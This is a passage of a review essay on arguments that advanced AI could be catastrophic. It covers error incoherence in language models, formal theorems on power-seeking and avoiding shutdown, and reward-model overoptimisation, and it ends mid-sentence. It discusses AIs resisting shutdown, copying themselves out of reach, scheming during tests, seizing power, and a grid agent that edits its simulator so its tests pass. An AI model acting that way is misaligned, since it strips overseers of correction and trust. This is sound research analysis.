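Sohl-Dickstein and others later replaced the raters with experiments on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and looked at how its mistakes varied. They split the error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over the attempts, so it reflects a consistent tendency towards the wrong result. Variance is how much the attempts differ from one another. The study's main measure is variance as a share of total error, with both added up over all the questions in a set. It runs from 0, where all the error is systematic, to 1, where all of it is inconsistent.

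A multiple-choice question with four options shows how this works. Suppose that the right answer is A, and treat each response as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen letter and 0 for the others. Using squared distances gives these results for three imaginary models:

| How the model responds | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Each letter a quarter of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
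| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The third model is much better than the other two, and it has the highest incoherence score. The study's main results for multiple-choice questions use a different distance measure, based on the probabilities a model gives to each option, but Hägele and colleagues found the same broad patterns with squared distances.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and safety questions on topics such as being disconnected. For each attempted software repair, the study recorded which automatic checks the repair passed.

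Their most robust finding is that variance made up a larger share of a model's error on questions it reasoned about for longer. The same was true of software tasks that took more actions. Among the Qwen3 models, the relationship was almost identical at every size, although the larger ones got more answers right.

Models also tend to reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared a model's longer attempts at each question with its shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably less consistent, but accuracy was similar. This comparison controls well for difficulty, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. Some wrong answers may take more steps to justify, in which case the question itself would cause longer attempts to be spread over more answers. And when the researchers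 told models to reason for longer, the share of error due to variance usually fell slightly.

Averaging several attempts helped much more. With o4-mini on the science questions, it reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts combined and left bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo its actions. But an agent can sometimes make several attempts before it acts. The company agent, for example, could draft a contract 30 times and compare the drafts before sending one.

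### Larger models and imitation optimisers

The results on model size are less clear. As Qwen3 models got larger, variance made up a smaller share of their error on easy general knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose noisily. Total error fell in every group, so the larger models were better even where their remaining mistakes were less consistent.

A separate experiment tested something closer to a goal-directed machine. Hägele and colleagues used a simple program that moved in fixed-size steps towards the bottom of a mathematical function shaped like a stretched bowl. They trained small language models of various sizes to imitate the program by predicting its next step. They then let each model continue from its own predictions, so that early mistakes could affect later steps.

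Larger models ended up closer to the minimum. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased, and at every size, variance made up a growing share of the error as the model took more steps. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long sequence of steps.

If powerful AI developed in the same order, that would be good news, because the catastrophe argument concerns a system that becomes very good at pursuing goals before it has acquired the right one. But every training example in the experiment came from a program heading for the correct point, so no wrong goal fitted the data equally well. The smallest models missed the point because they couldn't do the calculations, so it would be odd to call them misaligned.

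### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

The first version of the paper called its measure simply "incoherence". RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that readers would take the word in its ordinary sense and conclude that capable AI will be too muddled to pursue a goal. The measure rates a system that almost never errs as highly incoherent if its few errors are scattered, and a broken program that gives the same answer to every question as perfectly coherent. Even ideal play varies between attempts in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is to be unpredictable.

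A member of the research team replied that the name had caused a lot of confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. Sohl-Dickstein also replied, apologising for sloppiness in the accompanying blog post and saying that the measure is separate from how often a model fails and from how consistent it is when it succeeds.

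RobertM had written that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein still defended the substance of his claim, answering that two of the three settings in the paper's summary of the question show a clear link between intelligence and inconsistent errors. But those two are his 2023 survey and the bowl experiment. The third setting, which tests ordinary language models on questions with known answers, bears most directly on real AI systems, and its results are mixed.

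RobertM also complained that the paper ignores AIs that scheme. Sohl-Dickstein said that a schemer fits the framework easily, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which would show up as bias. That is true when the schemer is acting on its plan, but during a test it would have reason to behave as its developers hoped, and its only visible errors would be unintended mistakes. RobertM said in the later discussion that such a system would look incoherent but friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. The objection is fair, but Bostrom's treacherous turn raises the same difficulty for any test of behaviour, not just this study.

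### From these models to stronger ones

Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025, and the length of task that AI agents can complete has risen steeply since then. Current models may easily handle sequences of actions that strained the ones in the study. This doesn't refute the study, which is about the kind of errors that remain rather than their number, but we can't infer from it how long a plan today's strongest systems could sustain.

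Sohl-Dickstein thinks the trends should extrapolate. Much of the progress in AI has come from patterns that researchers found in small systems and that held in far larger ones, and he expects measured relationships between kinds of error to predict superintelligence better than thought experiments do. His case is strongest for the relationship with length, which appeared in every setting. Model size doesn't yet show a consistent trend to extend. In 2023 he acknowledged that sufficiently intelligent systems might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent, and he proposed watching for when intelligence and coherence start to rise together.

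If the pattern holds, it counts against one version of the catastrophe argument, in which an AI carries out a secret plan over months, perhaps through many copies of itself. Such an AI would have to pursue the same harmful goal consistently. If the company agent hides a debt in three runs out of a hundred, for a different reason each time, it is unreliable and may do serious damage, but its lapses aren't steps in a single plan. In the blog post, Hägele and colleagues compare such failures to industrial accidents and imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

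The reassurance applies only when training specified the goal correctly. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts. The first is the average gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the second is the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, which rewarded correct answers or working code. As models become more capable, they expect variance and the first gap to shrink towards zero while the second gap stays the same. So if the company agent's training rewarded reported profit when its developers wanted honest profit, a more capable agent would make fewer random errors and inflate the accounts more consistently. Hägele and colleagues therefore recommend more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

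## Would most goals lead an AI to seek power over people?

An AI that consistently inflates a company's accounts threatens humanity only if its goal also gives it a reason to take power away from people. The instrumental convergence thesis is the usual argument that almost any goal would. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel. Omohundro and Bostrom defended the thesis in ordinary prose. Since 2019, several researchers have tried to prove versions of it, and their proofs make it easier to see which parts are well supported.

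### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve their goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

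In his definition of instrumental convergence, Bostrom goes from saying that a means is useful to saying that agents will likely pursue it, and connects the two claims only with the word "implying". Thorstad objects that agents have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Gallow makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because trying would take up their time and might well fail.

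An agent that pursues power may want only a modest amount. Most people want a salary, but few rob banks and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc gives the example of a father who needs some resources to look after his children but doesn't always need more. Svarc was criticising Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who had used instrumental convergence to argue that very powerful AI might destroy humanity. They replied that they were sympathetic to the general point, and that AIs might want power but not strongly enough to seek our extinction.

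These examples show a real gap in the reasoning, but they are weaker evidence of how an AI would behave. People refrain from robbing banks partly because they care about others, and whether an AI would care is the point in dispute. Thorstad would not be surprised if AIs were misaligned to some degree. But an AI that set slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned and harmless. An AI willing to disempower humanity would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care so much about something else that it would accept that loss.

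### How the theorem works

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave "almost any goal" a precise mathematical meaning. Their model world has a finite number of states, and the agent's actions move it from one state to another. A goal is a reward function, which gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

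Suppose a robot must choose between shutdown and two other states, A and B, and will stay for ever in whichever it picks. The rewards for the three states are 5, 1 and 0 in some order, so there are six ways to assign them. In two of the six, shutdown gets the 5 and the robot does best by shutting down. In the other four, it does best by going to A or B. The counts are the same for any three different numbers, so we can make them without knowing the robot's goal.

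The same reasoning works for n other end states. If we draw the value of every state independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the n + 1 states is equally likely to have the highest value. So:

Probability that avoiding shutdown is best = n / (n + 1)

With two alternatives to shutdown, the probability is 67 per cent. With 99 alternatives, it is 99 per cent.

The general theorem covers paths as well as end states. Suppose that going right at a junction allows every pattern of future states that going left does, once we relabel the states, and some extra patterns too. For any reward function that makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that makes right better. So in any count of reward functions, at least as many favor right as favor left, and in some counts more favor right because of its extra options. In this sense, keeping options open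 is optimal for "most" goals.

Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over a range of reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get the reward there. A state that lets the agent settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards.

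For agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favour not dying straight away, although few of them resemble the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower anyone else.

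Real agents are rarely optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that agents don't have to be optimal to tend to seek power. The tendency appears in any decision-making procedure that is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it to many different outcomes. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), went further and predicted that most objectives anyone could write down would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

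That prediction goes well beyond the theorems. In the small example, every end state, including shutdown, has the same 1/(n + 1) chance of being best under a random goal. Turner and colleagues make the same observation about a robot in a room, which would tend not to idle permanently in any one spot.

### Counting sheep

Thorstad exploits this feature of the theorem. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a large region called Dreamland, made up of m harmless states. An agent that enters can move freely between them, perhaps counting a different number of sheep in each, but it can never leave. In the small example, the chance that a random goal favours staying out is now:

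n / (n + m)

With 99 states outside, the chance is 99 per cent if Dreamland has one state, 50 per cent if it has 99, and about 1 per cent if it has 9,900.

If we trust the count of states, engineers can remove the danger by telling the AI about Dreamland. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the reply that no sophisticated agent would care how many ways there are to count sheep. But if the number of states doesn't matter in Dreamland, it is hard to see why it should matter that shutdown is only one state.

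I think Dreamland defeats the counting argument but not Omohundro's older one. His chess robot has no more use for Dreamland than for shutdown, because it can't play chess in either. His argument depends on what the goal is about, not on how we divide the world into states. It also has limits that the theorem obscures. As *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out, an agent that wants to fetch a coffee needs to survive only until the coffee arrives. Only a goal with a much broader scope would require survival and resources on a much larger scale.

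Thorstad also accuses Turner and colleagues of setting out to show that agents will seek power over people, but instead proving a result about avoiding shutdown. An AI that wanted to disempower humanity would have reason to resist shutdown, but an AI could also resist shutdown for other reasons. Their definition of power doesn't make the result about power over people either, since an agent that wants to save the whales has more power, in their sense, when it is better placed to save them. The accusation is fair, although resisting shutdown would be serious enough. If the company agent has to stop its owner from shutting it down, it needs some power over its owner. How much it needs depends on how hard people try and on what else it could do, such as copying itself to a server they can't reach.

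His other objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, so rearranging that goal tells us little about what it will do. Suppose someone meets an old lady at a crossing and values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make them a robber, but that doesn't mean they were close to robbing her. Now add blackmail and murder as options, with still lower values. Of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four options, 18 make some crime the best choice, yet the old lady is in no more danger than before. The process that gave this person their values protects her, and the model of Turner and colleagues doesn't include such a process.

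### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for the training process. They assume that an agent learns a goal in training, and they consider only goals for which its training behaviour was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

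Suppose that the company agent has trained only in simulated firms. It now runs a real one, and the owner asks it to shut down, in circumstances unlike any it has met. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any goal that fits the training and makes shutdown the best choice here.
2. Pick another state that the agent could reach from here and keep returning to, and swap its value with the value of shutdown.
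3. The new goal fits the training equally well, because the agent never visited either state in training.
4. Under the new goal the agent refuses to shut down, because it can collect the higher value again and again.

If there are n states like this, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour refusing. Therefore, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour refusing, if the agent gives enough weight to the future.

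The proof assumes that training picks at random among all the goals that fit. Krakovna and Kramar list this among the simplifications they would like others to examine, along with the assumption that the agent can't get back from the new situation to anything it saw in training. If values in new situations were random, training would teach an agent nothing about how to behave in them. But the CoinRun agent carried over a habit of heading for the end of the level. Similarly, a model that had learned to follow its owner's instructions might also follow an instruction it had never seen before. Whether it would depends on which goals training tends to favour, and we can't learn that by counting the possible goals.

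### What power is, and when it predicts behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) accepts that the theorems rest on narrow assumptions about goals and environments. But he thinks the critics have missed a "kernel of truth" in them, which he tries to preserve in a more general framework.

In Tarsney's framework, a lottery gives a probability for each possible final outcome. An agent's position determines which lotteries it can bring about, and a wider range of lotteries means more power. Tarsney considers an agent that maximises expected utility. To represent our ignorance of its goal, he draws the goal from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible goals and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. He then compares four ways position X might offer a wider range of lotteries than position Y.

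| X gives more power than Y if | What the random agent does |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and at least one more | Chooses X more often than Y |
| X extends Y's range in every direction | Almost certainly chooses X |
| After we relabel the outcomes, X offers every lottery that Y does, and more | Chooses X at least as often as Y, and sometimes no more often |
| After we relabel the outcomes, X extends Y's range in every direction | Chooses X more often than Y, but not always |

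Showing that survival is a convergent goal here doesn't require counting states. Destruction leaves an agent with only one possible lottery over outcomes, the one that occurs without it. An agent that survives can usually still get that lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too.

Gallow warns that results like these can be true but uninteresting. If power means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is obviously useful, but so are birthday candles that you give up nothing to get. Tarsney answers that his results also bear on what an agent would give up for power. If one position extends another's range in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will take at least a small risk to get the position with the wider range.

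Real options seldom line up so neatly, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what his random agent will choose. We can see why from a version of his proof with four outcomes. Suppose that a government will pass exactly one of four laws, and the agent can have one of two kinds of influence:

- A veto lets it strike out one law, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each.
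- A campaign lets it raise one law's chance to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

An agent that is easy to please values three of the laws at 1 and the remaining law at 0. One that is hard to please values a single law at 1 and the rest at 0. Each uses its influence as well as it can:

| | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
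| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants the veto because it only needs to block one bad law. The other agent wants the campaign. This is true whichever law each agent hates or loves, so treating all the outcomes alike doesn't settle which option should rank higher. Any complete ranking has to put the veto above the campaign, below it or level with it, and in each case some population of random agents will mostly choose differently.

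Suppose the agent has a third possibility, choosing the law itself. This is absolute power in Tarsney's sense, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It is worth 1 to both agents, the most any position could be worth to either. Expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so near-absolute power is worth almost as much. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict behaviour better when AIs have a good chance of near-absolute power. In a world of many strong rivals, the thesis may predict very little, because seeking power is risky and rules out things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life.

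Even in the example of the four laws, convergence doesn't settle whether an agent should try to grab absolute power when the attempt might fail. Suppose that failure is worth 0. The easy-to-please agent can already get 1 from the veto, so it has nothing to gain by trying. The hard-to-please agent can get 1/2 from the campaign, so it should try only if its chance of success is above 50 per cent.

An agent can gain power in this sense without anyone else losing any. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could have any topping by asking. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, which is the situation the catastrophe argument concerns.

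### If agents also care how they get there

Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes. Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia that can also care about its own actions. For example, Sia might want to calculate the digits of pi and prefer not to interrupt this to conquer the world. Gallow draws Sia's desires at random and asks which choices would be rational given those desires.

In a single decision between any two options, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more options, some biases appear:

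- Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance. A gamble mixes outcomes Sia likes with outcomes it doesn't, so its value tends to be middling and is less often the highest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances of choosing each of three options are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.
- It leans towards options that allow more choices later. If it can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, it will wait nine times out of ten, because today's is the favourite only one time in ten.
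- In many simple decisions, it leans towards keeping its desires as they are, since a Sia with different desires might later choose something that the present Sia doesn't want.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. A bias towards having more choices can even favour risking death. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. All else being equal, Sia will probably play, because playing leads to more choices.

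Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is open to challenge. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The result about pairs of options is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose Sia chooses among 100 detailed plans, each equally likely to be the best, and 90 of them begin with raising money. No plan has an advantage over any other, but there is a 90 per cent chance that Sia will begin by raising money. Replying to critics, Gallow grants that Sia is somewhat biased towards early steps that lead to more plans, but notes that such plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against them. Gallow has no idea which bias would be stronger. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper more favourable to instrumental convergence, acknowledges that the size of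 these biases is still unknown.

Gallow also warns that one outcome can be more likely than another without being likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. Similarly, Sia might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but very unlikely to do either.

Whether to side with Gallow or Tarsney depends partly on which goals we think AIs could have. An AI with strong preferences about its own conduct might turn down even absolute power. Tarsney accepts this but replies that if we know nothing about an AI, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. Developers, however, know something about the AIs they train, and are trying to instil a dislike of seeking power.

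### When taking power would be worth it

Carlsmith's conditions for dangerous power-seeking avoid the problem of choosing a distribution over goals. The conditions on agency require that the AI can plan, that its planning drives what it does, that it carries its plans through, and that it considers plans for taking power. The findings of Hägele and colleagues on long tasks are relevant to whether an AI would carry its plans through.

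An AI's task partly determines whether it looks far enough ahead for power to be useful. If the company agent has ten minutes to finish some code, it has no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help, but it has plenty of time if its task is to make the company grow over five years. Carlsmith notes that an AI could also develop a long horizon by accident. For instance, an AI trained to be harmless might come to care about minimising harm in the distant future.

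To show when seeking power would be an AI's best option overall, Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. Whether stealing is her best option depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how content she is with her job. Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping the job is worth 60 to her, getting caught is worth 0, and getting away with it is worth 80 after subtracting for the lies and for life on the run. With an even chance of success, the theft is worth 40, so she stays honest. She would need a chance above 75 per cent to change her mind, or above 90 per cent if a pay rise made the job worth 72.

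Developers therefore have many ways to keep an AI from seeking power without giving it perfect values. They can make an attempt to gain power less likely to succeed, for example by monitoring the AI closely or securing the computers it runs on. They can try to train it to dislike deceiving people. They can also ensure it gets much of what it wants by cooperating. Societies similarly prevent crime both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong.

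A large enough advantage would weaken most of these protections. An AI that could take over the world very easily, as the traditional argument assumes, would need to see only some benefit in doing so over its best alternative. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have such an advantage if AI capabilities rose extremely fast. But slightly weaker AIs would already exist by then, and people could have used them to strengthen security and to monitor the new one.

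So a defender can still make a strong conditional claim. If an AI cares about large-scale results far into the future, can take near-absolute power at little risk, and would get much less of what it wants under human control, then it has a reason to take power, whatever those results are. Unless it has a strong aversion to taking power by any route, it will probably act on that reason. This claim doesn't assume that goals are drawn at random, so the objections from Dreamland and the old lady don't apply to it. Whether real AIs meet its conditions depends on how they are trained and on how far ahead of everyone else they get.

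A defender also doesn't need most AIs to meet the conditions. Tarsney says that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Carlsmith thinks that humanity's control will probably come to depend on AIs not choosing to seek power, or on people stopping them, even if no single AI could take over alone. If people rely on several powerful AIs to keep one another in check, the AIs could work together against them. The AIs could also do enormous damage if each separately stopped taking instructions.

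## What goes wrong when an imperfect measure is optimised harder?

An AI has a strong reason to take power only if people would otherwise stop it from getting what it wants. Developers would not deliberately give an AI a goal that people would stop it from reaching, but they can't train a model directly on what they want. They train it on a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a score from human raters. Defenders of the catastrophe argument expect small flaws in the proxy to cause large harms once AI becomes very good at raising the score.

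The general idea is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." While nobody is working hard to raise a firm's reported profit, a high figure usually means the firm is doing well. Once the company agent searches thousands of plans for the one with the highest reported profit, some of the top-scoring plans will rely on accounting tricks. A measure that is good enough for comparing ordinary plans can therefore be useless when an agent optimises hard and picks the most extreme one.

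### Simple systems that gamed their scores

In 2020, researchers at DeepMind had a list of about 60 cases in which an AI met the literal terms of its objective without doing what its designers intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead of learning to lift it and place it. In the video game Coast Runners, a boat earned extra points for hitting green blocks along a race track, so it went round in circles hitting the same blocks and didn't complete the course.

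These failures were harmless, and the designers could fix each one once they had seen it. For the Lego task, they could also require the red block's top to be above its bottom and the block to line up with the blue one. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that a poor algorithm might never have found the loophole and might have ended up closer to what the designers wanted. A better algorithm makes a slight mistake in the reward matter more, but it also finds better legitimate solutions, such as the surprising move that helped AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in a game of Go. Examples alone don't show which effect is larger as optimisation gets stronger.

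### Why the shape of the error matters

A simple calculation helps. Write the proxy as a sum:

Proxy score = true value + error

Imagine that the company agent is choosing among plans, and that each plan's true value and error are independent draws from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case:

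Expected true value = proxy score × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

With equal variances, the fraction is a half. The best-scoring of 100 plans will have a proxy score of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8. The best-scoring of 10,000 will have a score of about 5.4 and a true value of about 2.7. The chosen plan's true value is always lower than its score, but it still rises as the agent searches harder. If the error had nine times the variance of the true value, true value would still rise, but only a tenth as fast as the score.

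The result changes if the error has heavy tails, which means that extreme errors get rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a well-known example of heavy tails. Suppose the chance that a plan's error exceeds x is 1/x³, for any x above 1, and nothing else changes. The average true value of the plans that pass a given score is then very different:

| Minimum proxy score | Average true value with normal error | Average true value with heavy-tailed error |
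|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.015 |

With normal error, a plan that scores 20 most likely gets 10 from true value and 10 from error. With heavy-tailed error, about one plan in 8,000 has an error above 20, while a true value near 20 practically never occurs, so almost every plan that scores 20 is an ordinary plan with an enormous error. A developer who looked only at typical plans would get little warning, because the heavy-tailed error in this example has a smaller variance than the normal error.

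Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general result for measures whose error is independent of true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, selecting harder and harder eventually brings average true value back to where it would be with no selection. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper bound, average true value rises without limit.

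The same problem can defeat a common safeguard. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from the model they started with, and they measure the distance with KL divergence. This is zero when both models give every output the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. If a chatbot behaves exactly as before, except that one answer in a million exploits a flaw in the scoring worth a billion points, its average score rises by 1,000. Its KL divergence barely changes, provided that errors that large are only moderately rare to begin with.

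Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are trained to predict the answers people will prefer, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also ran an automated search for text that the larger model would overrate, and found nothing worth exploiting. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, but the results are still encouraging for the models they tested.

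The assumption that error is independent of true value is harder to defend. In one of their examples, plans with a true value between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans have no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value, but mediocre plans still get the highest scores because only they have errors that can raise their scores. The benefit of selection again shrinks to zero.

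The title of this paper uses "catastrophic" in a narrow sense. In these examples, heavy optimisation wastes effort because it leaves people with an average plan, but that is no worse than picking one at random. The mathematics implies real harm only if a high score comes at the expense of something people value.

### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study that situation in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). One of their examples is a recommendation system whose designers care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The designers can't easily measure variety or well-being, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

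Say the system starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. Changing each value to 5 raises the total to 20, the highest possible, and raises the proxy from 2 to 10. But if no value can fall below zero, the proxy reaches its maximum of 14.1 when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two values are zero. The total is then also 14.1, which is less than at the start.

Their theorem generalises the example. However low a level of true value we name, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually takes us below it, given these assumptions:

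- People want more of every attribute, and raising any attribute uses up a limited resource.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad.
- The proxy ignores at least one attribute completely, and the AI raises the proxy as far as it will go.
- At least one ignored attribute can fall low enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

The theorem applies only if the proxy completely ignores something. A reward model trained on human judgements may give well-being some weight, but too little. In the example, if well-being and variety each get a tenth of the weight of the other two, the final total is 15.5. That is still worse than the starting point, so badly underweighting something can also do harm, but the theorem doesn't guarantee unlimited harm in this case.

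The last assumption matters just as much for the catastrophe argument. A neglected attribute of a news feed can fall only to a limited extent, while neglecting human survival could end in extinction, but only if an AI were able to affect survival and gained something by reducing it.

### Over-optimisation in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting human judgements is expensive, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

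They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and R the gain in gold score. These curves fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between methods and proxies. Roughly, α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's flaws catch up. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the point where true reward peaks:

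| Method | Gold score peaks at | Gold score is back where it started at |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d = α/2β | 2 times that distance |
| Reinforcement learning | d = e^(α/β − 1) | About 2.7 times that distance |

Gao and colleagues used best-of-n results up to n = 1,000 to correctly predict the shape of the curve up to n = 60,000. The extrapolation is much smaller when measured in d, which grows only from 2.4 to 3.2 over that range.

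Proxies that were larger or trained on more data withstood optimisation better. Surprisingly, making the optimised model larger did not make the proxy fail sooner. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about the effect of capability in general.

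Independent normal error can't produce a peak, so something else must have caused the decline. Gao and colleagues think the main reason is that optimisation produced answers unlike any the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that large errors tend to come with features people dislike.

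*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, from the Qwen3 family, had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and chose the best of up to 8,192 answers. The peak gold score rose in line with the square root of log M, which grows by only 40 per cent over that 500-fold range, so extra feedback raises the peak slowly.

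They also derived a ceiling on the benefit in a simplified model:

Gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true value, K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more feedback can raise the upper limit. The formula gives an upper limit on the benefit of optimisation and doesn't predict harm.

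The experiments of Aouad and colleagues confirm that the old pattern holds in newer open models, but they are a poor guide to the strongest systems of 2026. The proxies are small, the gold standard is still a model, and the researchers selected and reweighted finished answers without training a model on the reward. A chatbot that writes bad answers also has no way to hurt people on a large scale. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves may no longer hold once models can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

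### Could almost any goal be fatal if an AI pursued it far enough?

A falling score can mean anything from a disappointing answer to the end of the world. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, distinguish these outcomes using two reference points. Baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the AI. Orthogonal value is what they would get from a world that developed independently of human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves people slightly below the baseline, whereas a catastrophe takes them a long way towards the orthogonal value, undoing much of what human activity has achieved.

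The same researchers had already tried to prove when an imperfect goal leads to catastrophe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), an AI knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. Random behaviour is safe in their model, because doing serious damage takes skill. One example is a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and has to reduce outages. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

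Their theorem gives the least information about human preferences that a safe proxy must contain:

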